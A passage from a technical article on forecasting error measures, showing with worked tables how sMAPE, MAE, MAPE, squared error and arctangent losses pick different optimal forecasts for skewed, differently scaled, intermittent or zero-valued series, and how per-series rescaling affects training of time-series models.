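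The agreement between sMAPE and MAE depends on the outcome's logarithm having a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Much positive data with a long upper tail is roughly like this, so a model trained on sMAPE will often behave much like one trained on MAE. But symmetry alone isn't enough. If the outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, its logarithm is distributed symmetrically around ln 100, but 100 is the worst forecast in that range, with an expected sMAPE of 163.6%. Forecasts of 10 and 1,000 each have an expected sMAPE of 98.0%.

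### Outcomes of 1, 3 and 100

The 100 rows from the start of this section have two clusters of outcomes. In practice, this can happen when a product sells one or three units in an ordinary week and 100 in a promotion week, and the model has no input indicating when promotions occur. The table gives the sMAPE term for each combination of forecast and outcome, then the expected value.

| Forecast | Outcome 1 (30%) | Outcome 3 (22%) | Outcome 100 (48%) | Expected sMAPE |
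|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 196.0% | 116.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 188.3% | 120.4% |
| 100 | 196.0% | 188.3% | 0% | **100.2%** |

The best forecast is 100, although the median is 3. Forecasting 100 gives an sMAPE a little under 200% in the 52% of rows where the outcome is 1 or 3, and zero in the rest. Forecasting 1 or 3 gives almost 200% whenever the outcome is 100, and 100% whenever it is the other small number. The median is the worst of these three forecasts, and the mean, 49, is worse still, with an expected sMAPE of about 129%.

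The best forecast under sMAPE is also sensitive to small changes in the outcomes. If the 22 rows with an outcome of 3, about a fifth of the data, had an outcome of 1 instead, the expected sMAPE would be 94.1% for a forecast of 1 and 101.9% for a forecast of 100. The best forecast would therefore fall from 100 to 1. Under MSE, the same change would move the best forecast from 48.96 to 48.52.

Expected sMAPE has local minima at 1, 3 and 100, so a training procedure that moves downhill in small steps can settle at any of the three. Expected absolute error falls steadily towards 3 from both sides, so 3 is its only local minimum.

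When outcomes are spread widely, sMAPE behaves more like a count of misses than a measure of distance, because most misses receive close to the maximum penalty. The best forecast under sMAPE moves from the median towards the region where outcomes are closest together in ratio. Whether that is useful depends on the decision. A shop would be badly overstocked half the time if it stocked 100 units every week, but would miss nearly all of its promotion sales if it stocked 3. A forecast of 49 would be wrong every week, but it is the only one of these numbers that gives the right total over a year.

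### A constant guess that beats an informed forecaster

Scoring forecasts without considering which property of the distribution they represent can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting showed this by simulating a very volatile daily asset price. Each day's price is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that depends on the previous day's price and variance. The long-run average price is 1.

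Three imaginary forecasters predict the price one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the day's true mean, which equals the variance. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each, then added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but gives the optimal point forecast for whichever measure is in use.

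| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ price | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the market, has a lower absolute error than the statistician, and the statistician's percentage error is 18 times the pessimist's. The optimist beats the statistician when the error is divided by the forecast. The statistician beats both only on squared error.

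The statistician loses narrowly to the pessimist on absolute error because he forecasts the variance, which is more than twice the median price and too high on 68% of days. Each day's price is the variance times the square of a standard normal variable, and that square has a median of only 0.455. The pessimist's error is nearly the whole price on most days, but the average price is 1, so his average error is about 0.96. Mr. Bayes forecasts the median, 0.455 times the variance, and has an average error of 0.86, the lowest that knowing the variance allows.

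The huge percentage errors come from prices very close to zero. In this example, the expected percentage error keeps falling as the forecast shrinks towards zero, so a forecaster who minimizes it submits 0.0000000001, which scores 1.00 but gives no information about the market.

Gneiting recommends that whoever requests a forecast either announce the loss in advance or ask for a specific property, such as the mean, and then score the forecast with a loss that is consistent for that property. He quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observe that forecasters usually get no such guidance. When asked for their "best prediction", some give a mean and others a median or a mode. Choosing a training loss is the equivalent instruction for a model, and it determines which property the model is trained to predict, even if the user wanted a different one.

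### Means add up and medians don't

The choice matters most when someone adds forecasts together. A retailer may forecast sales for each product in each store, then add up the forecasts to plan a warehouse or a budget. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, whether or not the products' sales are related, but this isn't generally true of medians.

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 products, all with the lognormal demand described earlier, and that their sales are independent. Expected total demand is about 138,000 units, and the actual total will nearly always be between 125,000 and 150,000 because high and low sales largely cancel out. A model trained on MAE or sMAPE forecasts 100 units for each product, so its total of 100,000 is 27% below expected demand. A model trained on MAPE forecasts 53 for each, so its total is 62% below. A warehouse stocked to either total would run out,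 even though each forecast is optimal for its own product and loss.

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a smaller example with two products. Forecasts are coherent if the forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. Demand for each product follows the same skewed distribution, a gamma with mean 2. The table shows the best forecast for each product, the sum of those two forecasts, and the best forecast for total demand under three assumptions about how the products' sales are related.

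| Measure | Each product | Sum of the two | Total, unrelated sales | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Only the MSE forecasts are coherent, meaning that the forecasts for the individual products add up to the forecast for the total. For the other losses, the gap between the two is smallest when the products' sales rise and fall together, since the total then has nearly the same shape as each part. It is largest when one product tends to sell well in months when the other sells poorly, because the total is then less variable and its median is close to its mean. Under MAPE, the best forecast for the total of two unrelated products is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for each.

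The example leaves out sMAPE, but the condition derived above gives a forecast of about 1.74 for each product. These forecasts sum to 3.48, which is 13% below the expected total of 4. This is slightly closer than the sum of the medians, because the logarithm of a gamma variable has its long tail on the low side, which moves the sMAPE forecast above the median.

The commentary concludes that it makes no sense to demand coherence from forecasts meant to minimise MAPE, and that only squared error is suitable for evaluating coherent forecasts, unless the distributions are symmetric. That seems mathematically right. In practice, many companies want forecasts that add up and have a low MAPE, but no training method will give them both.

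Someone who never adds forecasts together may have good reason to want the median. A newsagent who loses as much on an unsold paper as on a missed sale should stock the median demand, because the cost is then proportional to the absolute error. Businesses whose costs level off the way sMAPE does seem less common.

Another option is to forecast the whole distribution and take a different point forecast from it for each purpose. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) forecasts a full distribution of daily retail sales for each item, then scores the median by absolute error and the (−1)-median by MAPE. This makes each score a fair test of the model. It also avoids judging one point forecast by several measures, which *Operational Research* (2023), a review of that field, says makes little sense.

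A forecaster can't recover the mean from a model that outputs only the median, because the median doesn't determine how far above it the mean is. If demand is lognormal, the forecaster also needs the standard deviation of log demand. When that standard deviation is 0.8, the mean is about 1.38 (e^0.32) times the median, but at 0.4 it is only about 1.08 times the median.

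## Series of different sizes

When a global model learns from many series, the loss also determines how much each series affects training. Suppose one product sells about 10 units a month and another about 10,000, and the model's forecast for each is 10% too high. The squared errors are 1 and 1,000,000, so the larger product contributes 99.9999% of the MSE. The sMAPE term is 9.5% for both products.

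Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, forecasts each product's sales this month as θ times last month's. A small product's sales rise from 10 to 11, and a large product's fall from 10,000 to 9,500. The θ with the lowest MSE is 0.95000015, which is almost perfect for the large product but 14% too low for the small one. Dividing each product's numbers by last month's sales before squaring the errors moves the best θ to 1.025, halfway between the values that fit the large and small products exactly, 0.95 and 1.1. Under sMAPE, those two values tie for the lowest loss, 7.3%.

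A big enough model with enough data and training could learn both patterns, and the weights would make no difference. Real models are limited in size, data and training, so fitting one series uses parameters and training steps that could have gone to fitting another.

Series in real data can differ in size by more than a factor of 1,000. *Deep Learning in Multiple Multistep Time Series Prediction* (Zang, 2017) uses daily views of about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. On the first day, the median page had 58 views and the busiest had about 2 million. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) reports that sales per item at Amazon roughly follow a power law over several orders of magnitude. Grouping the items by size and training a model for each group doesn't solve the problem, because each group is skewed in the same way.

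### Rescaling each series

The usual remedy is to rescale every series to a similar range, train on the rescaled numbers with squared error, and convert the forecasts back. The simplest scale is the series' average. DeepAR, Amazon's forecasting network, divides each series by 1 plus its average over the input period. The sales history used earlier (100, 130, 100, 80, 100) has an average of 102, so dividing by 103 gives inputs of 0.97, 1.26, 0.97, 0.78 and 0.97. The model then multiplies its predicted mean by 103 to convert it back to units.

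Standardisation also removes the level. It subtracts the mean, 102, and divides by the standard deviation, 17.9, which gives −0.11, 1.57, −0.11, −1.23 and −0.11. A series 1,000 times as large gives the same five numbers. This works only if each series is standardised with its own mean and standard deviation. Some pipelines use one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset, which preserves the differences in size.

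A single scale for a whole series can fit parts of it poorly. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that some researchers overlook this when they divide a series with a strong trend by its mean. If sales climb steadily from 10 to 1,000, the mean is about 505 and the rescaled values run from about 0.02 to 2, so early errors add little to the MSE.

Reversible instance normalisation, which Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, avoids much of this by calculating the scale afresh from each input window. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, break it into steps:

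1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the input window.
2. Subtract the mean from each input and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Multiply the result by a learned number α and add a learned number β, which are the same for all series.
4. Run the forecasting network.
5. Undo step 3 by subtracting β and dividing by α.
6. Multiply by the window's standard deviation and add its mean.

If α is 1, β is 0 and the network outputs 0.5 for the window above, the forecast is 102 + 0.5 × 17.9 ≈ 111. Berthelier and colleagues found that steps 3 and 5 made practically no difference to accuracy.

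In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026), a large model trained on raw values forecast worse than every normalised version on all metrics. Yet its final training loss was lower than the worst normalised version's, so training loss was a poor guide to which model would forecast better.

### Undoing the rescaling before the loss

Step 6 has a side effect if the loss comes after it. Let a be the window's mean, b its standard deviation, z the rescaled outcome and ẑ the network's output. The outcome in units is y = bz + a and the forecast is f = bẑ + a, so

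(f − y)² = b²(ẑ − z)²

The mean cancels out of the error, but the standard deviation, b, remains. If the two products have standard deviations of 2 and 2,000, squared error gives equal errors on the rescaled numbers weights of 4 and 4,000,000. The large product therefore dominates the loss as much as before, even though the network's inputs are now comparable. With absolute error the weight is b, so the large product's errors count 1,000 times as much.

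Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) derive this weight in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*. Their remedy, which takes one line of code, is to rescale the outcome with the same a and b and compute the loss on ẑ − z. They prove that multiplying any training series by any positive constant then leaves every step of training unchanged, as long as a and b grow in proportion to the series. This is only approximately true when the code adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero.

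They tested it on three artificial wave-shaped series with scales of roughly 1, 3 and 10. With MSE in original units, the model learned the largest series about 50 times faster than the smallest. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, reduced the gap to about 10 times. With the loss on rescaled values, the model learned all three at a similar pace. They then multiplied some of a set of eight real datasets by 10. Under MSE in original units, multiplying a dataset by 10 cut its average validation error during training from 2.6 to 1.9, although the data were no easier to predict. Under the rescaled loss, the difference was below 0.002%.

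The effect on trained models depends on how mixed the training data are. Stepka and colleagues pre-trained four architectures on a large collection of datasets, the way developers build time-series foundation models, which forecast new series with little or no further training. The rescaled loss gave a lower MASE in all 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, with an average reduction of 18.8% on the widely used GIFT-Eval benchmark. For smaller networks trained only on forecasting-competition data, the average improvement was 1.9%, and the rescaled loss did better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

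MASE divides by each series' own past error, so it favours training methods that give series equal weight. That advantage is less likely to explain Berthelier and colleagues' result, because they scored forecasts by MSE in original units, on customers and dates that the model hadn't seen. Training on the rescaled loss still gave a lower test MSE than training on MSE in original units, by 29% to 43% on electricity data, but by at most 4% on solar data and less than 1% on road traffic. They suspect that models generalise better when small and large series count equally. Because the gain was large on only one of the three datasets, adopting the rescaled loss without checking it on one's own data is risky.

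Developers haven't settled on either option. Of the 24 foundation models in Stepka and colleagues' survey, 14 seem to compute the loss in original units and seven on rescaled values, and only nine papers state the choice outright. The 14 include two, Lag-Llama and the first Moirai, whose likelihood-based loss changes only by a constant, so the choice doesn't affect their training. Software libraries differ as well. PyTorch Forecasting computes its losses in original units, while TSLib computes MSE and even sMAPE on rescaled values. (For sMAPE, subtracting the mean causes problems of its own, which the next section covers.)

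### Scales from the past and scales from the outcome

Normalised squared error and MAPE both divide an error by a measure of size. The important difference is when the forecaster learns that size. Gneiting notes that multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal point forecast. Past average sales, s, are such a constant, because the forecaster knows s beforehand and it stays the same whatever happens next:

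E[(f − Y)² / s²] = E[(f − Y)²] / s²

Both sides are lowest when f is the mean of Y. A divisor that contains Y can't come outside the expectation, and one that contains f varies with the forecast, so the optimal forecast changes in either case. Suppose next month's sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150, and past sales averaged 100.

| Squared error divided by the square of | Formula for the best forecast | Best forecast |
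|---|---|---|
| Past average, s | E[Y] | 100 |
| Outcome, Y | E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] | 60 |
| Forecast, f | E[Y²] / E[Y] | 125 |

As with absolute percentage errors, dividing by the outcome lowers the best forecast and dividing by the forecast raises it. If the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the best forecasts under sMAPE are 50 and 150. Each has an expected sMAPE of 50%, compared with 53.3% for a forecast of 100.

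Choosing s therefore affects how a limited model trades accuracy on one series against accuracy on another, as θ did for the two products, but it does not change the best forecast for either series. A divisor that contains the outcome changes the best forecast for every series, even for a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly. MASE divides by a scale computed from past data, so training on it gives the median of each series, as training on MAE does.

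It is easy to include the outcome in the scale by accident, for example by dividing a series by its average over the whole training period, which contains the values the model is learning to predict. With the five months of history above and an outcome of 50 or 150, the six-month average is 93.3 or 110, and the best forecast falls from 100 to about 92. In a long series the effect is negligible. Some developers include the outcome on purpose. According to Stepka and colleagues, two foundation models, YingLong and Timer-S1, are trained with a loss divided by the average absolute size of the actual values they are learning to predict. For a forecast of a single date, this gives the same weighting as MAPE. Over many dates the average varies less from one possible future to another, so the distortion should be smaller.

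### Training on logarithms

Training on ln y also makes errors comparable across series of different sizes, without a scale for each series. Multiplying a series by 1,000 adds 6.9 to each of its logarithms and leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a forecast that is 10% too high has an error of 0.095 at any size. The exponential function converts the forecast back to the original units.

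A model trained with squared error on logarithms learns to predict the mean of ln Y. Converting back gives e^E[ln Y], the geometric mean of Y, which is below the ordinary mean unless the outcome is certain. If sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150, the geometric mean is 86.6, while the ordinary mean is 100.

If the outcome is lognormal, its geometric mean is also its median, so the modeller can recover the mean by multiplying by exp(σ²/2), the factor from the previous section, where σ is the standard deviation of ln Y. The correction grows quickly with σ and needs a good estimate of it. If σ is really 1 and the estimate is 1.2, every corrected forecast is about 25% too high. Errors on the training data usually understate σ, so it is better to estimate it from held-out data.

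The factor is exact only for lognormal outcomes. For the 100 rows from the previous section, with outcomes of 1, 3 and 100, the geometric mean is 11.6 and the corrected forecast is 106.5, more than twice the true mean of 49. An alternative is to multiply by the average ratio of outcomes to uncorrected forecasts on held-out data. This does not require a particular distribution, but it assumes that the ratio varies in the same way for all the series that share the correction.

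Davydenko and Fildes (2016) warn in *Forecast Error Measures* that forecasts converted back from logarithms are optimal only under absolute error, because they are medians. This is true when the logarithms are symmetrically distributed, but training with absolute error on the logarithms gives the median whatever the distribution.

Zang used this combination for the Wikipedia pages, in a contest that scored entries by sMAPE. Zang reasoned that a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio and should behave much like a percentage error. The tanh formula for sMAPE confirms this for small errors. Zang also tried MSE, MAPE and sMAPE as training losses, and none gave better forecasts. This is weak evidence about losses in general, because the network's sMAPE was 45.9%, worse than the 44.3% from a simple median of several past medians.

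Tofallis (2015) makes the fullest case for logarithms in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*. He proposes replacing MAPE with the log accuracy ratio, ln(f/y), because MAPE is biased towards low forecasts. The squared log ratio is 0.48 whether the forecast is twice or half the outcome. In his simulations, random errors multiply the true value, so larger values are more scattered, and choosing between models by the log ratio worked far better than choosing by MAPE. He also proves that a regression fitted by least squares on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean, while a model fitted to minimise MAPE predicts no simple statistic.

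The proof is useful because it makes clear what the forecasts mean. The simulations are weaker evidence, because they use multiplicative errors, which logarithms turn into additive ones, and because MAPE is a weak baseline. They don't show that the log ratio beats normalised squared error or sMAPE. The squared log ratio also has no upper limit. A forecast 100 times too high has 44 times the loss of one that is twice too high, compared with about three times under sMAPE. A single outcome wrongly recorded as tiny can therefore greatly increase the total loss. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median of the log ratio as a measure of bias, which limits that problem in evaluation.

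### When size should count

Giving each series equal weight makes sense when the units are arbitrary. If a dataset mixes tourist arrivals with unemployment rates, their raw errors can't be meaningfully compared, and recording a series in kilograms instead of tonnes would multiply its squared errors by a million. Public benchmarks often mix units this way. Equal weight makes less sense for a company forecasting its own sales, because 1,000 surplus units usually cost it more than one surplus unit.

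If each unit of error costs the same, a 10% miss on the product that sells 10,000 costs 1,000 times as much as a 10% miss on the one that sells 10. Raw squared error gives the larger miss a million times the weight, while dividing squared error by s², the square of the series' scale, gives both misses the same weight. Dividing by s instead gives the right ratio, and the optimal forecast is still the mean.

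| Squared error divided by | 10% miss, sales of 10 | 10% miss, sales of 10,000 | Random variation, sales of 10 | Random variation, sales of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| s | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| s² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The last two columns show the expected loss of a perfect forecast when customers buy independently of one another, so that the variance of monthly sales is about equal to the mean. This makes small series much noisier in percentage terms. Dividing by s² makes their unpredictable variation dominate the loss, so the series don't get very equal weight. Dividing by s makes the expected losses of the two products about equal.

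DeepAR does something similar through sampling. After rescaling, Salinas and colleagues pick training windows with probability proportional to the series' scale, partly because the few large series would otherwise appear too rarely and partly because accurate forecasts for fast sellers may matter more to the business. With squared error on values divided by s, this sampling would be equivalent to dividing the original squared error by s instead of s².

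Units may not be the right measure of importance either. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) want error measures for supply chains to be independent of scale but accept weights for something like profitability. A product that sells 10 units at €5,000 brings in the same revenue as one that sells 10,000 units at €5, so a retailer could reasonably give a 10% error the same weight for both.

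A series' size can also help a model predict it. The road-traffic series in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) measure how full a lane is, from 0 to 1. A lane close to 1 can't get much fuller, but rescaling each series hides the difference between that lane and a half-empty one. In an experiment across many datasets, rescaling lowered a network's MASE by 5% on average and raised its MAE by 2%. Giving the network each series' scale as an extra input kept the improvement in MASE and brought its MAE slightly below that of the network trained on raw data.

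Berthelier and colleagues also got better results on traffic data when they normalized with one mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset rather than a separate pair for each window. This held at all four combinations of input and forecast length. *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing* (2026) found the same on a standard electricity-transformer dataset. A modeller can give series equal weight in the loss and still keep their sizes in the network's inputs, because the loss and the inputs can be scaled separately.

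## Zeros, values near zero and negative values

Comparing a forecast and outcome as a ratio works when both are positive, but a lot of real data is zero or negative. A spare part sells nothing in most weeks, a solar panel produces nothing at night, and the return on a share is often negative. Squared error can handle all of these because it depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome. sMAPE divides by |f| + |y|, which causes problems in each case.

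| Outcome | Forecast | Squared error | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 200% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 200% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 163.6% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 200% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 24.01 | 192.2% |

### Outcomes of exactly zero

If the outcome is zero and the forecast f is positive, the relative gap is f/f = 1, so the sMAPE term is 200% whatever the forecast. The textbook chapter *Error measures* points out that forecasts of 100 and 1,000 get the same score when nobody bought anything, though the difference matters a lot to a production planner. In training, the slope of the loss is zero for such a row, so it contributes nothing to the model's update.

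Only a forecast of exactly zero can do better, but the formula then gives 0/0, so the error has to be defined separately. In the contest to forecast Wikipedia page views, Zang counted 0/0 as an error of 0. Suilin (2018), the published code of Artur Suilin's winning entry in the same contest, does the same after rounding the forecasts to whole page views. This seems the obvious choice because the forecast was perfect, and it has a large effect on which forecast is optimal, as the next example shows.

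Zeros are a bigger problem for MAPE, which is undefined whenever the outcome is zero, whatever the forecast. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?*, every intermittent series contained a zero, so MAPE was undefined for all of them. The MAPE comparison therefore excluded the type of data on which the error measures disagreed most. According to *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013), much commercial software reports a MAPE for such series anyway. Some programs do this by skipping the zeros, which ignores the model's forecasts for days without sales.

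### Outcomes near zero

A forecast of 0.1 for an outcome of 0.01 has the same sMAPE term as a forecast of 10,000 for an outcome of 1,000, because both forecasts are ten times the outcome. For a solar panel whose output peaks at 1 around noon, a dawn error of the first kind is trivial. Its term is still more than 15 times that of a noon forecast of 0.9 for an outcome of 1, which has a term of 10.5% and a slightly larger absolute error.

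Values this small are also often imprecise. If a meter records two decimal places, it stores a true value of 0.014 as 0.01, and a forecast of 0.014 then has an sMAPE term of 33%. Vanegas Arias and colleagues mention this kind of rounding as a reason percentage errors are unstable even for nearly perfect predictions. sMAPE still causes fewer problems here than MAPE, which has no upper limit and gives a forecast of 0.1 an error of 900% when the recorded value is 0.01.

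### Forecasts and outcomes with opposite signs

When the forecast f and the outcome y have opposite signs, |f − y| = |f| + |y|, so the sMAPE term is always 200%. For an outcome of 0.1, a forecast of −0.1 therefore scores worse than a forecast of 5.

This makes sMAPE unsuitable for standardised data, where values below the series' average are negative. The five months of sales used earlier have a mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 17.9. Suppose the next month's sales are 100, which is −0.11 after standardisation. A forecast of 103 becomes 0.06 and has a term of 200%. A forecast of 80 becomes −1.23 and has a lower term, 167%, although it is much worse. In the original units, the terms are 3.0% for the forecast of 103 and 22.2% for the forecast of 80.

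Minimising expected sMAPE can also lead to poor forecasts. If the standardised outcome has a standard normal distribution, a forecast of 0 has the maximum expected sMAPE, 200%, even though 0 is the mean. The best forecasts are about 0.75 and −0.75, which tie at about 133%. A model trained on sMAPE would settle on one of these values, even with no evidence that the outcome was more likely to have that sign.

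For sales, the remedy is to convert forecasts and outcomes back to original units before computing sMAPE, as Suilin's code does. There is no such remedy for a series that really crosses zero. Hewamalage and colleagues note that percentage measures require a meaningful zero, which Celsius and Fahrenheit lack. A forecast of −1 °C for an outcome of 1 °C gives an sMAPE term of 200%, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 30.2 and 33.8, give 11%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* adds that series with zeros or negative values are common.

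### A product that sells ten units or none

Suppose a product sells nothing on a given day with probability p, and otherwise sells 10 units. The model can't tell in advance which days will have sales. The table gives the expected loss of each candidate forecast, with 0/0 counted as an error of 0.

| Chance of zero sales | Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected sMAPE |
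|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 70 | 7 | 140% |
| 30% | 7 | **21** | 4.2 | 84.7% |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | **3** | **60%** |
| 60% | 0 | 40 | **4** | **80%** |
| 60% | 4 | **24** | 4.8 | 154.3% |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | 6 | 120% |

The best forecast under MSE is the mean, 10 × (1 − p), where p is the share of days with zero sales, so it falls gradually from 7 to 4 as sales become rarer. Under MAE and sMAPE, the best forecast stays at 10 while fewer than half the days have zero sales, then drops to 0 once more than half do.

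Suppose a shop orders the forecast amount every day for 30 days and keeps any unsold units. With p = 0.3, it needs about 210 units. It orders 210 if it uses the MSE forecast and 300 if it uses either of the other two, in which case about 90 more unsold units build up every month. With p = 0.6, it needs about 120 units. It orders 120 if it uses the MSE forecast and none if it uses either of the other two, in which case it has no stock to sell.

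If unsold goods spoil overnight, an order of 4 or 7 is no use either, because it is too much on a quiet day and too little on a busy one. The shop should stock 10 or nothing, depending on its costs. At p = 0.6, stocking 10 wastes 10 units on 60% of days and stocking none misses 10 sales on the other 40%, so stocking 10 is cheaper if a missed sale costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wasted unit. A florist with good margins would stock 10 despite the optimal sMAPE forecast of 0, but would need to know p to make that decision.

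Whether 0 is the optimal sMAPE forecast also depends on how the scoring software treats 0/0. If it counts 0/0 as 200%, the same error that any other forecast gets when the outcome is zero, the best forecast is 10 however rare sales are. The best forecast is also 10 if the software leaves undefined terms out of the average, because a forecast of 0 is then scored only on days with sales, when it has the maximum error.

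Training can miss the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE. At p = 0.6, every positive forecast has a term of 200% on the zero days, so only the days with sales affect the gradient, and they push the forecast up to 10. A model that starts with a forecast of 1 will end at 10, with an expected sMAPE of 120%, even though a forecast of 0 would have an expected sMAPE of 80%.

The best forecast can jump to zero at a lower p when sales vary in size. Suppose that sales on days with any sales follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of 100, for which the lowest possible expected sMAPE is 58.3%. The best positive forecast has an expected sMAPE of 200% × p + 58.3% × (1 − p), while a forecast of 0 has 200% × (1 − p). Zero is the better forecast once p is above about 41%. The median, which minimises MAE, isn't zero until p reaches 50%. Kolassa warns that sMAPE favours a zero forecast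 for sufficiently intermittent series, and calls that forecast typically useless.

MAE and its rescaled versions don't help much when many values are zero. *Error measures* gives the example of customers who buy independently at average rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The median is zero in all three cases, so a flat forecast of zero has the lowest MAE. Slides from the business-software company SAP (2016) add that MASE has the same bias.

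### Suilin's floor under the denominator

*How it works*, Suilin's explanation of his winning model, says he couldn't train on sMAPE directly because it is a step function when the true value is zero and undefined when the prediction is zero too. He trained on a modified version instead:

200% × average of |f − y| / max(|y| + |f| + 0.1, 0.6)

The denominator is never less than 0.6. When |y| + |f| is 0.5 or less, the loss is the absolute error times a constant. When the sum is well above 0.5, the extra 0.1 hardly matters and the loss is close to ordinary sMAPE. A forecast of 0.1 for an outcome of 0.01 has a loss of 30%, compared with 164% under ordinary sMAPE.

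He also suggested the absolute error of log(1 + y) as an alternative, which he considered close enough to sMAPE for training. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The table shows how both behave when the outcome is zero.

| Forecast when the outcome is 0 | sMAPE | Suilin's loss | Absolute error of log(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 200% | 33.3% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 200% | 166.7% | 0.41 |
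| 1 | 200% | 181.8% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 200% | 198.0% | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 200% | 200.0% | 6.91 |

Suilin's loss replaces the step with a steep ramp that ends at about 0.5. That suited the contest because he rounded his final forecasts to whole numbers. Any forecast below 0.5 became zero and scored perfectly on a page with no views. But beyond the ramp, the loss is nearly flat again. For the product that sells 10 units or none, with p = 0.6, training moves a forecast below about 0.85 down to the optimum of 0 and a higher one to 10. The logarithmic loss avoids this problem because it keeps growing.

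Neither loss changes the best forecast for this product, which remains 10 at p = 0.3 and 0 at p = 0.6. With the logarithmic loss, this is because the best forecast is always the median, as it is with absolute error on plain logarithms. The logarithmic loss is easier to train on than sMAPE, but a model trained on it won't forecast average sales.

Hewamalage and colleagues call Suilin's formula "rather ad-hoc", and their main objection is that the threshold depends on the units. For example, if the values in a dataset never exceed 0.2, such as how full a quiet road is, and the forecasts stay in that range too, |y| + |f| is always below 0.5, so the "modified sMAPE" is just MAE multiplied by 3.3. For sales in the thousands, the threshold has no effect except at zero. The 1 in log(1 + y) has the same weakness, because log(1 + y) is almost equal to y for very small values.

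The unit in the Wikipedia contest was one page view, and a floor of about half a view made sense. Anyone who borrows the formula has to choose the constants again for their own units. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* uses Suilin's constants unchanged to score demand forecasts, because its two datasets have values close to zero and it follows an earlier study's protocol.

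### Arctangent losses

Sungil Kim and Heeyoung Kim took a different approach in 2016 with the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE):

MAAPE = average of arctan(|f − y| / |y|)

Kim and Kim's mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) treats the absolute error and the outcome as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle and measures the angle between the outcome's side and the longest side. As the outcome shrinks to zero, the percentage error goes to infinity, but the angle only approaches a right angle, π/2 or about 1.57. This avoids the infinite values of MAPE, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that every non-zero forecast for a zero outcome still has the maximum error of π/2, however close it is, and that 0/0 is still undefined.

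Minimising MAAPE also pushes forecasts towards zero more than minimising sMAPE does. For the product that sells 10 units or none, a forecast of 0 has an error of arctan(1) = π/4 on days with sales, half the maximum, while a forecast of 10 has the maximum error of π/2 on days without. If 0/0 counts as zero, the best forecast becomes 0 as soon as more than a third of days have no sales, which is a poor property for a measure designed for intermittent demand.

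Vanegas Arias and colleagues built on MAAPE in a 2025 paper at IJCAI, an AI conference. They first squared the percentage error inside the arctangent, creating a loss called MASPE that is smooth where the forecast equals the outcome. They argue that the prediction with the lowest MASPE also has the lowest MAAPE. This is correct when the outcome is known, but the best forecasts can differ when it is uncertain. If the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 50 under MAAPE and about 59 under MASPE.

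Their full proposal, SMASPE, needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U for the data, and applies MASPE twice:

SMASPE = average of arctan(((f − y) / (y − L))²) + arctan(((f − y) / (U − y))²)

The first part of SMASPE measures the error relative to the outcome's distance from the bottom of the range, and the second relative to its distance from the top, so errors near a peak count as heavily as errors near zero. With L = 0, a zero outcome still causes a division by zero, so SMASPE was also tested with "loosened" bounds that extend the range by 10% at each end. For the product that sells 0 or 10, the loosened range is −1 to 11. Every forecast then has a finite loss and 0/0 never occurs, but the best forecast is still close to either 10 or 0, at about 9.98 for p = 0.3 and 0.03 for p = 0.6.

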